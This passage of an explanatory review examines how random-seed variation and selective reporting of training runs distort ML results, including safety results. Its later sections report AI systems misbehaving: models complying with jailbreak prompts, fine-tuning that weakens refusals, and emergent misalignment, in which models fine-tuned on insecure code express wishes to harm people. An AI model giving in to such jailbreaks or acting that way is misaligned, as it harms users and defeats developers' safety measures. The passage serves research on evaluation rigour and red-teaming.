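Other groups repeated their training and found little variation. The most substantial evidence comes from Meta. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve programming problems, and compared three versions of the reward, from lenient to strict, with three seeds each. After 6,000 steps, the solve rates of the 32-billion-parameter models had standard deviations of about half a point or less. The lenient reward gave 61.7 ± 0.5 percent and the strictest gave 61.6 ± 0.2 percent. The 7-billion-parameter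 models varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

That makes nine large runs without an outlier. If one run in three went wrong, as in the Greek experiment, nine good runs in a row would happen less than 3 percent of the time. Few teams have the compute for such a check, since a full run in this setting used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours.

*SD-Search* (2026) reports similarly small variation for models with 3 billion parameters that answer questions with a search engine. Over five seeds, the new method averaged 42.8 percent and an older one 40.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

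Results vary slightly more in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which compares three reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent that works in the command line. The runs differed in the step at which the team saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate, so they are near-replicates and don't isolate the effect of the seed. Their averages ranged from 20.2 to 21.8 percent on the main group of benchmarks and from 26.5 to 28.5 percent on a second group that the team had held back during development.

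Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On one set of command-line tasks, the three runs scored 13.5, 8.6 and 12.4 percent. Raoof and colleagues attribute most of this variation to test noise. When they tested one checkpoint twice, its scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a finance test with only 50 tasks. The gain they claimed from reinforcement learning on the main benchmarks was about 5 points, well above the variation between runs.

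### What might separate steady recipes from unsteady ones

Larger models may vary less between seeds. In the Meta experiment, the 32-billion-parameter runs varied less than the 7-billion-parameter ones, but the two models also differed in developer and earlier training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found a related pattern in pretraining when they compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged. In larger models they later converged again, but in smaller models they never did. Models with similar predictions may still score differently on a task, however.

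A larger model doesn't guarantee consistent results across seeds. The agent that learned the Indeed click so erratically had 35 billion parameters. Sahu and Pandey taught the same click to a different agent with 7 billion, and it averaged 81 percent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 points and no complete failures. The erratic agent and the Greek model are both mixture-of-experts models, so the routing between experts might make training less predictable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raise that possibility but leave it unresolved.

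The choice between supervised and reinforcement learning doesn't predict how much results vary across seeds either. *SD-Search* describes its supervised comparison model as slightly more stable than the two that used reinforcement learning, but the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.8 points, a difference too small to establish with five seeds. The Greek model, which varied far more, had only supervised training.

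A better-supported factor is what the score measures. An average over many different skills varies less than any one of them, because a run that does badly on one may do well on another. If *m* skills vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, their average varies by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If five benchmarks each vary independently by 5 points, their average varies by only about 2.2. The command-line agents came close to this pattern, with averages that agreed within about 2 points while single benchmarks differed by up to 5. Averaging did not help in the Indeed test, because most of its screens called for the same click, and a run that missed it on one screen tended to miss it on the others. Averaging also helps less when one component varies widely, as logic did in the Greek experiment.

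A model's overall score can stay steady across seeds while the way it fails changes. At Meta, solve rates varied by half a point, but the share of hard problems on which the strictly rewarded model gave a wrong answer or crashed varied by 3.3 points. Some of the larger spread may be test noise, because the hard set has only 123 problems. Safety researchers often measure one specific behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, so steady averages of broad capability should give them little reassurance.

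The variation between seeds also depends on the training method, even when the model and task stay the same. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three ways of adapting a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On one tool-use test, the new method, which trains an image given to the model as input, scored from 68.4 to 83.2 percent across three seeds, while the two established methods stayed within 1.6 points. On the study's other tests, the new method had standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.1 points, so nobody could have predicted the wide spread from those results.

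Longer training has no consistent effect. The Meta runs stayed close together for thousands of steps, while the main command-line agent trained for only 48 steps and its reward peaked at 0.51 before falling to 0.14. Raoof and colleagues claim stability only for the period before that collapse, so their 2-point figure applies only to models saved before it. The amount of data doesn't explain the unstable cases either. The Greek recipe used about 59,000 reasoning examples. Sahu and Pandey varied the number of examples from 7 to 14 and the capacity of the trainable add-on weights eightfold, and neither change made the click reliable.

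Which checkpoint a team measures can matter more than how long the run lasts. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests coding agents that try to improve a 4-billion-parameter language model by training it. Most scores varied by 1 to 3 points across three seeds. For models trained by one agent, Claude Code, the final maths score varied by 5.6 points, but choosing the checkpoint that did best on a substitute test reduced the variation to 1.7 points. Both figures are honest measurements, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

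The reassuring results from Meta and from Raoof and colleagues cover only the variation from reinforcement learning, because every repeated run began from a model that had already been through the same supervised training. Another team that follows the recipe from the beginning will also repeat the supervised stage, which can add variation. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain supervised fine-tuning varied by only 0.1 points over three seeds, but a supervised method with several stages varied by 1.6 over four. Three reinforcement learning runs from one shared checkpoint scored 69.2, 67.7 and 67.2 percent. The 69.2 came from the original run, which the researchers had before they tried other seeds.

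Runs with the same starting point can still produce different results, as the Indeed runs did. Sahu and Pandey think the agent's initial behaviour caused the differences. Before training, it produced the right click in only 1.4 percent of samples, so each run had to learn to click correctly almost from scratch. That cannot be the full explanation, because by their measure the agent was initially even less likely to declare a task finished, and it learned to do so in nearly every run.

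Most of these comparisons rest on three runs per recipe, which is too few to rule out an occasional failure. If a recipe fails in one run out of ten, all three runs will look fine 73 percent of the time. Even at the 30 percent failure rate that Sahu and Pandey estimate for the Indeed click, all three would look fine about a third of the time.

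## How much does choosing among runs inflate a result?

If a team reports every run, the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out, and the average score approaches the technique's true average as runs accumulate. If the team instead picks runs for their good scores, the reported result makes the technique look better than it is. The size of this error depends on how widely the runs vary and how many the team had to choose from, and in simple cases it can be calculated.

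### The best of several runs

Suppose a recipe's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A team runs it *n* times and reports only the highest score. On average, that score will be

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here *x* is a score measured in standard deviations from the mean, φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below *x*. A run that scores *x* is the best only if the other *n* − 1 runs all score lower, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. The factor *n* appears because any of the *n* runs could be the best.

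| Runs to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Inflation if the standard deviation is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Picking the best of three runs inflates a result more than half as much as picking the best of ten, and going from ten runs to 100 adds less than one standard deviation. A team can therefore mislead itself with just a couple of reruns after a disappointing result.

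Measurements on real models follow this curve closely. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares the best seed with the average seed on 1,965 datasets, using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, the best of 10 seeds beat the average by 0.016 and the best of 100 beat it by 0.026. The second gap is about 1.6 times the first, the same ratio as in the table. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose training always ends at the same solution, showed no inflation.

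A team can search through seeds without meaning to. Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small image classifier with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a publishable advance. Picard worries more about ordinary trial and error, because each time researchers adjust a setting and retrain, they also get a new random draw, even if the adjustment does nothing. Someone who tries 20 useless adjustments and keeps the best has in effect taken the best of 20 seeds, and may believe that the adjustment they kept worked.

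A lucky seed can also make a method look more efficient than it is. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and found that a lucky seed could reach the same quality score as an unlucky one with as little as half the compute. A paper that compared one run of each method could report this difference as a twofold gain in efficiency.

Picking the best run also favours training recipes whose results vary more, a problem Clary and colleagues describe for game-playing programs. Suppose one recipe averages 80 with a standard deviation of 2, and another averages 77 with a standard deviation of 8. The expected best of five runs is 82.3 for the first and 86.3 for the second. The worse recipe looks better even though both had five runs, but anyone who adopts it and trains once should expect 77.

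### A gain from a technique that does nothing

Reporting several runs instead of one offers little protection against an inflated result if the team chose which ones to report, though it makes the result look more careful. Suppose a technique has no effect, and test scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The team trains ten seeds with the technique and reports the best three, then trains three baseline seeds and reports them all.

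On average, the best three of ten normally distributed scores lie 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 1.07 standard deviations, or 5.3 points. The three baseline runs should average out to the mean, so the paper will typically show a gain of about 5.3 points from a technique that does nothing.

The same calculation accounts for most of the distortion in the sycophancy example. The eight finished runs have a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so the lowest three should average about 9.6 points below the mean by chance alone. In the example they averaged 15 percent, which is 11.5 points below the true mean of 26.5 percent.

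The chosen runs also resemble one another. The three published sycophancy results, 12, 15 and 18 percent, have a standard deviation of 3 points, less than a third of the standard deviation across all the runs. Readers would see a large effect with small error bars and conclude that the technique is powerful and reliable.

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured how often such a selection would produce a false positive in a statistical test. Differentially private training adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any single training example, and this noise is an extra source of chance variation between runs. They fine-tuned an image classifier with 500 seeds at each of several noise levels. They then simulated a dishonest researcher who draws ten of the 500 runs, keeps the best three as the "proposed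 method", and draws three more at random as the "baseline". Both sets come from the same method, so any difference between them is due to selection or chance.

They repeated this 1,000 times at each noise level. A paired t-test at the 5 percent level, which should give about 50 false positives, gave between 141 and 191. Many papers use a looser rule and claim an improvement if the new method's mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus its standard deviation. That rule gave between 345 and 402 false positives. The t-test did better because it requires a very large gap when comparing only three runs.

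The simulation also shows that selection can produce false positives even when a training recipe gives steady results. Without any privacy noise, the 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, yet the looser rule still gave false positives 345 times in 1,000. Both tests measure the gap relative to the spread, so selection can make a tiny difference look statistically convincing. The harm is limited, though, because a false gain of 0.02 points is too small to persuade anyone to change how they train a model.

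The choice of seed can decide whether a technique appears to help or harm. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a method that uses majority voting to train models on their own answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points on one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points on two others. The average change is close to zero, but a paper that included only the best seed would have reported a 4-point improvement.

### Dropping the runs that collapsed

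Leaving out failed runs can do more damage than choosing the best ones, and it often looks more respectable. Suppose a technique scores 90 in the 80 percent of runs that finish properly and 40 in the 20 percent that collapse. Its true average is

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 40 = 80$$

Suppose a stable baseline scores 85 on every run, while the technique averages 80 across all its runs, 5 points worse. If the team drops the collapsed runs as "failed", the technique's average rises to 90 and it appears 5 points better.

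Dropping failures inflates the average by the collapse rate multiplied by the gap between good and collapsed runs, which here is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. Training more models doesn't reduce this inflation. A team that trained 1,000 models and dropped the 200 that collapsed would still overstate the average by 10 points, and the size of the study would make the inflated figure look trustworthy.

A small study can get the same wrong result even if it reports every run. The chance that three runs all avoid collapse is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so about half of three-run studies of this technique would report a 5-point gain. Most of the rest would include one collapse, average 73.3 and report a loss of nearly 12 points. No combination of three runs would average out to the true loss of 5 points.

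In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues ran a standard algorithm 250 times on Cartpole, a simple task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70 percent of the runs scored around 20 and had essentially failed, while the other 30 percent scored around 250. The average across all runs is therefore about 89, which is not typical of either group. Leaving out the failed runs would raise the average to around 250, nearly three times as high.

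The Greek reasoning model is a milder case. Its three runs averaged 73.8, but leaving out the run that scored 68.7 would raise the average to 76.3. That 2.5-point increase is nearly as large as one of the effects Kirouane and Petrocheilos were trying to interpret (3.2 points).

A score for only the runs that didn't collapse can still be useful. Someone who can easily recognise a collapsed model will discard it and train another, and wants to know how good the eventual model will be and how many runs it will take to get it. At a 20 percent collapse rate, each usable model takes 1.25 runs on average. An honest paper would report that the technique scores 90 when it works and fails in one run out of five. The baseline may still be the better choice if a collapse is hard to recognise, as it could be when the model writes fluently but no longer tends to refuse dangerous requests.

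### Stopping when the result looks good

Even without selection, a test at the 5 percent level will find a difference between two identical recipes about one time in 20. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same algorithm on a simulated robot control task in two groups of five seeds and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031). They also found that the real error rate can exceed the nominal 5 percent with so few runs. At five seeds, it was about 10 percent for a common alternative to the t-test that resamples the existing scores to estimate their uncertainty.

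Each additional comparison increases the chance of a false positive. With a 5 percent threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent, for five independent comparisons and 64 percent for 20. The simplest correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. This works only if the team counts every comparison, including those it decided not to publish.

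*Optional stopping* is a less obvious way to get several chances at a significant result. A team trains three runs with its technique and three without, tests the difference, and finds that it isn't significant. It adds three more runs to each side and tests again, stopping as soon as the result is significant. The result is biased even though the team reports every run, because it would have trained more if the last test had not been significant.

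If the technique has no effect and the team tests after each of five equal batches, the chance of a false positive at some point is about 14 percent. With ten batches it is about 19 percent. These figures are lower than for independent comparisons because each test reuses the earlier runs, but the chance keeps rising with each added test. The team can prevent this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or using a stricter threshold for each test. With five planned tests, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 percent.

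Reseeding until a run succeeds is an extreme form of choosing among runs. Suppose a team wants a single run at least 5 points above the baseline, its technique has no effect, and the standard deviation is again 5 points. Each run has a 16 percent chance of reaching that margin. A team prepared to try ten times has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one such run, and it might publish after the second or third attempt without realizing that it had been selecting among runs.

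### Tuning one side harder than the other

Researchers usually try several values for training settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and keep the one that scores best. This is necessary, because readers learn little from a technique tested with bad settings. But the winning setting's score is probably partly luck, for the same reason that the best seed's score is.

If a team tries *m* settings that are all equally good, and averages *r* runs of each, the winner's score will on average be too high by

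$$c_m \, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}$$

where *c* comes from the same table as before. With 20 settings, one run of each and a standard deviation of 5 points, the inflation is 9.3 points. Three runs of each setting reduce it to 5.4. If the team tuned the baseline equally hard, both sides would be inflated by about the same amount and the comparison would be roughly fair. Often, though, researchers tune their own technique with care and run the baseline on its default settings. The whole 5.4 points then counts as an improvement, on top of any real benefit that tuning would have brought the baseline.

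Unequal tuning has distorted whole lines of research. Dufour and colleagues cite a study of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which most of the reported gains disappeared once every method had the same tuning budget. While checking a newer method for private training, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a record of 97.34 percent with the older method that the newer one was supposed to improve on. They had given the older method a powerful model and some tuning. The newer method reached 95.05 percent on the same model.

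Patterson and colleagues measured how often tuning on few seeds leads to a wrong conclusion. They took four algorithms and six small control tasks, and ran every combination of settings 250 times to establish the correct ranking on each task. They then simulated 10,000 papers, each of which used far fewer runs to tune the algorithms and compare them. The share of papers that ranked the algorithms wrongly was:

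| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The errors in this simulation came from the ordinary practice of trying many settings on a few seeds, with the same number of seeds for every algorithm. The bias is larger for algorithms with more settings to try. A new alignment technique often adds settings, so this practice will tend to favour it over an older and simpler baseline.

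The remedy is to choose settings with one set of runs and measure performance with another. Patterson and colleagues used three runs per task to pick one group of settings for each algorithm across all six tasks, then discarded those scores and trained the chosen version again with 250 new seeds. All 10,000 simulated papers that used this procedure got the overall ranking right. The procedure took about 1,760 hours of processor time, less than the 2,210 hours for conventional tuning with ten runs, because most of its runs used one version of each algorithm. However, it doesn't find the best settings for each task, so it cannot reliably rank the algorithms on any single task.

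The choice of measurement can also let luck inflate a result. When Verma compared several ways to stabilise a mixture-of-experts model, one method ranked first on held-out accuracy at step 40 but fourth on peak training reward within 100 steps. A team that chooses between such measures after seeing both results can usually find one that favours its technique.

### How many runs a claim needs

A team that reports everything still needs enough runs to detect the effect it is looking for. Suppose it trains *n* runs with a technique and *n* without, and both sides have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

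$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

To be significant at the 5 percent level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because chance would push the measurement below the line as often as above it. To pass 80 percent of the time, the true effect δ has to be a further 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

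$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Verma calls this calculation the *variance budget*. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about what Verma measured between runs, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs on each side, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 98. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. By the same formula, three runs on each side can reliably detect only differences of 11 points or more, and an exact calculation for such small samples would raise that figure. With one run on each side, the two scores must differ by 2.77 standard deviations, or nearly 14 points, before the gap exceeds what chance would usually produce.

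Few teams can afford this many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect, instead of 80, and calculated that they needed about 11 runs per side for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, but they couldn't afford either.

Their estimate is also much less certain than it looks, because the formula squares a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. The 95 percent interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, which gives anything from 3 to about 400 runs for the largest effect. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which covers speech recognition models, gives a similar warning about a spread estimated from six runs. It calculates 94 runs for one comparison between accents, but advises reading that figure as "more than anyone will train".

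Small pilot studies tend to make teams plan too few runs. Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation on average, and that an error of 40 percent is not unusual. A team that underestimated it by that much would plan 7 runs when it needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot alone, which is realistic for simulated robots but not for large language models.

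The formula must use the standard deviation between training runs. Verma warns against substituting testing noise or the variation between checkpoints of one run. Extra testing is a poor replacement for extra training when the runs themselves differ. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of network that learn to act in small grid worlds, increasing the evaluations per run from one to three reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference from 43 to 36.

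Claims about how often something happens require the most runs. The same study would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn a task, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. Likewise, if a baseline collapses in 10 percent of runs and a technique raises this to 20 percent, a team needs about 200 runs on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. With five runs per side, a team can't tell whether its technique doubles the collapse rate.

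Making the runs less variable also reduces how many the variance budget requires. Verma found that training with a 4-bit number format cut the standard deviation to about a third of that in the usual 16-bit format. Because the formula squares the standard deviation, the number of runs needed for one claim fell from 56 to about 7. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit format did not reduce quality, but withdrew that claim after applying the variance budget to it.

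Some claims need only one seed. Verma accepts a single seed for measurements such as text generation speed, where repeated trials on one model give a reliable answer, but not for a claim that training produced a 2-point gain.

### When selection does no harm

Choosing the best run does not distort the evidence if the claim concerns that model alone and the team tests it again on fresh data. The team did not use the fresh data to choose the run, so the choice cannot inflate the new score.

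How far the score moves on retesting depends on why the runs differed. If the variation between runs and the testing noise are both roughly normal, and each test has *n* questions, the chosen model should keep this fraction of its lead over the average:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2/n}$$

In the sycophancy example, the best model gave in on 12 percent of the questions, 14.5 points below the average of the finished runs. Testing noise on 500 questions is small compared with the differences between those runs, so the fraction is about 0.96. On 500 new questions of the same kind, the model should give in about 12.5 percent of the time, so selection misstates its sycophancy by only about half a point. The published average misstates the recipe's sycophancy by 11.5 points.

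The fraction can also be close to zero. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other. The models were almost equally good, and the best runs had been lucky with the particular images in the first half.

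Jordan then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each. For the smaller one, scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but real differences in quality had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger one, whose training was unstable, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. By the formula above, the best of ten small models would keep about 7 percent of its lead on new data, and the best of ten large ones about 86 percent. Selecting the best run is therefore more useful to a developer when training is unstable, but it also makes a paper more misleading about how well the recipe typically works.

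Retesting matters because nobody can tell in advance which case applies. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines models for which software can prove that small changes to an image won't alter the answer. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

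The fresh data must also resemble the situations the claim covers. Jordan's image classifiers had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times as much. A retest on familiar inputs may therefore miss differences between models that appear only on unfamiliar ones.

In differentially private training, a model chosen for its seed might lose its privacy guarantee even if its accuracy holds up on fresh data. The guarantee depends on an attacker being unable to predict the noise added during training, and Bao and Bindschaedler point out that choosing a seed by any rule an attacker could know or repeat makes that noise easier to guess.

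## Do safety measurements differ between runs of the same recipe?

Researchers have measured variation between runs mostly on abilities such as maths and programming. A few groups have measured it for safety and found that some results hold for every seed they tried, while others vary between seeds by as much as the effects that safety papers report.

### Same data, different weaknesses

Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data would leave a model open to the same jailbreaks. Their work included the same-seed reruns, but the main experiment started from 75 public models with a billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three pretraining runs on a dataset differed only in their seed. The researchers gave every model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, producing 150 models.

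Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged which answers were refusals. A model's *vulnerability profile* is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each prompt. Chang and colleagues compared models by the correlation between their profiles. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, so even two identical models would fall short of a correlation of 1. The researchers corrected for this noise:

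$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here *r* is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. The researchers estimated these reliabilities by comparing one half of each model's answers with the other half.

| What two models share | Correlation of profiles | Prompts that nearly always work on one model and also on the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between attack templates that reverse |
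|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowers it by only another 0.032. If a team filters its pretraining data, trains a new model and finds that different jailbreaks work on it, the filter may not be the cause, because another run on the old data would have changed the list of working jailbreaks nearly as much. The same ordering appeared in all 25 datasets. On one dataset, the researchers also found the gap between models that share a run and models that share only a dataset at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and again after replacing the safety training data.

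Much of the 0.811 correlation arises because all these models tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and give in to the strongest attack templates. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, which combine 300 requests with 91 templates, to estimate each template's overall strength and each request's difficulty, then subtracted both. After this adjustment, the gap in correlation between models from one pretraining run and models that shared only a dataset grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

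The classifier could have inflated the gap, because it will make the same errors on two models that write nearly identical answers. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, compared with 0.203 from the classifier on the same answers. The classifier may exaggerate the gap somewhat, but its errors don't explain the whole gap.

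A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weak points, needs to know how often the best template on one model is also the best on another. This happened 27 percent of the time with a new pretraining seed and 67 percent with a new safety-training seed. The 67 percent is the right baseline because each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts, so the best template often differs even between closely related models. Larger leads are more reliable, but when one template beat another by more than 20 points, the order still reversed in 8.9 percent of comparisons across pretraining runs, compared with 0.05 percent within one run.

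The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. When a model had a new safety-training seed, comparing its profile with those of one reference model from each of the 75 pretraining runs identified the right run every time. Fifty random prompts were enough to do this in 98 percent of trials. For models from unfamiliar runs, matching the model to its dataset succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

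### How often a model gives in

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends little on the dataset, but how many work depends on it a good deal. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts and divided the variance between models among three sources:

| Source | Share of variance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12 to 70% |
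| Pretraining run within a dataset | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11 to 37% |

About half of the variation therefore comes from chance. The intervals are wide enough that the dataset might matter much more or much less than this estimate suggests, but chance contributes well above zero either way.

A dataset's average estimated from a single model has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation between datasets, which is 3.5 points. A researcher who trained one model on each of two datasets would rank the datasets in the reverse of the order given by their six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pretraining runs per dataset cuts the standard error to 1.99 points.

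These results come from small models. Pretraining one 7-billion-parameter model takes about 15,000 hours on a common type of GPU, so repeating the design at the size of commercial models would be extremely expensive. The gap between a shared run and a shared dataset was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Those three values don't show a clear enough pattern to predict the gap in a model hundreds of times larger.

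Chang and colleagues also left out the two reinforcement learning stages at the end of the public procedure they followed, because those stages add no safety data. Reinforcement learning could amplify small differences between models, as it did for the Indeed click, or it could push every model towards the same refusals, and we can't tell which from this experiment. The absolute rates also need care, because the classifier misses many refusals. A correction based on hand-checked answers lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8 percent to 27.8 percent.

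### Repeating the wrong stage

Most teams fine-tune an existing model rather than pretrain their own. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this damage depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds per combination. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model carried out.

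Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination, so the main finding held across seeds, but the size of the increase was less certain. After four passes through one dataset, the smaller model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap is testing noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. When Fraser and colleagues switched this randomness off, the remaining differences came from the training seed alone.

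The seed could also have changed a secondary conclusion. On average, the smaller model was more harmful when its word choice was more random, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model might have concluded otherwise. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

Repetition helps only if it covers the stage that varies. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for example because a privacy law requires it or because somebody has tampered with the data. Researchers commonly train one model, run the unlearning method on it several times and report the spread. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show what this leaves out. If *Z* is the score after unlearning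 and *S* is the seed of the original training run, the total variance is

$$\operatorname{var}(Z) = \operatorname{var}\big(E[Z \mid S]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{var}(Z \mid S)\big]$$

The first term of the sum is the variation between original models, and the second is the average variation from repeating the unlearning on one of them. Repeating the unlearning from a single model gives no information about the variation between models.

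Some unlearning methods involve no random choices, so they always give the same result on the same model. The common practice of repeating unlearning on one model, trained with a single seed, therefore shows zero spread and makes these methods look perfectly reliable. But when Lanyon and colleagues trained small image classifiers with 11 seeds, two such methods were the most sensitive of all to the original training seed. The single-seed approach can also overstate the variation if the one model happens to be unusually erratic under unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness, because it includes only one example of that approach for each dataset.

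The same applies to the jailbreak experiment. By the variance shares above, repeating the safety training indefinitely on one pretrained model would still leave an error of roughly 2.7 points in the estimate for its dataset. Three pretrained models with one round of safety training each give a smaller error of 1.99 points. An alignment team that always starts from the same base model can therefore report narrow error bars for a result that is specific to that model.

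### Emergent misalignment, seed by seed

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that this made it misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by expressing a wish to harm people. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A control model gets the same kind of training on secure code, or on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. If learning to write insecure code without warning the user causes the broader misbehaviour, the control should misbehave less.

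In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Every model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference in score between the secure-code and insecure-code versions of six of the models. A positive number means that insecure code did more damage, and an asterisk means that the excess is statistically significant.

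| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect on both seeds. Three others showed one on a single seed, and in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the control scored worse than the treatment on the second seed. Some of this inconsistency comes from the significance threshold, which the +1.34 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base missed and the smaller +1.02 for Qwen3-235B passed. In all five models with any significant result, the seed changed the size of the effect by as much as a factor of three, but not its direction.

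The seed also affects how early fine-tuning must stop to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early because models usually learn the coding task before they become misaligned. For one seed of Qwen3-235B, the latest safe checkpoint was at step 24, when the model had learned 97 percent of the task. For the other seed, it was at step 12, when the model had learned 75 percent. A developer who had studied only the first seed and always stopped at step 24 would have shipped a misaligned model from the second. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe until step 8 on both seeds.

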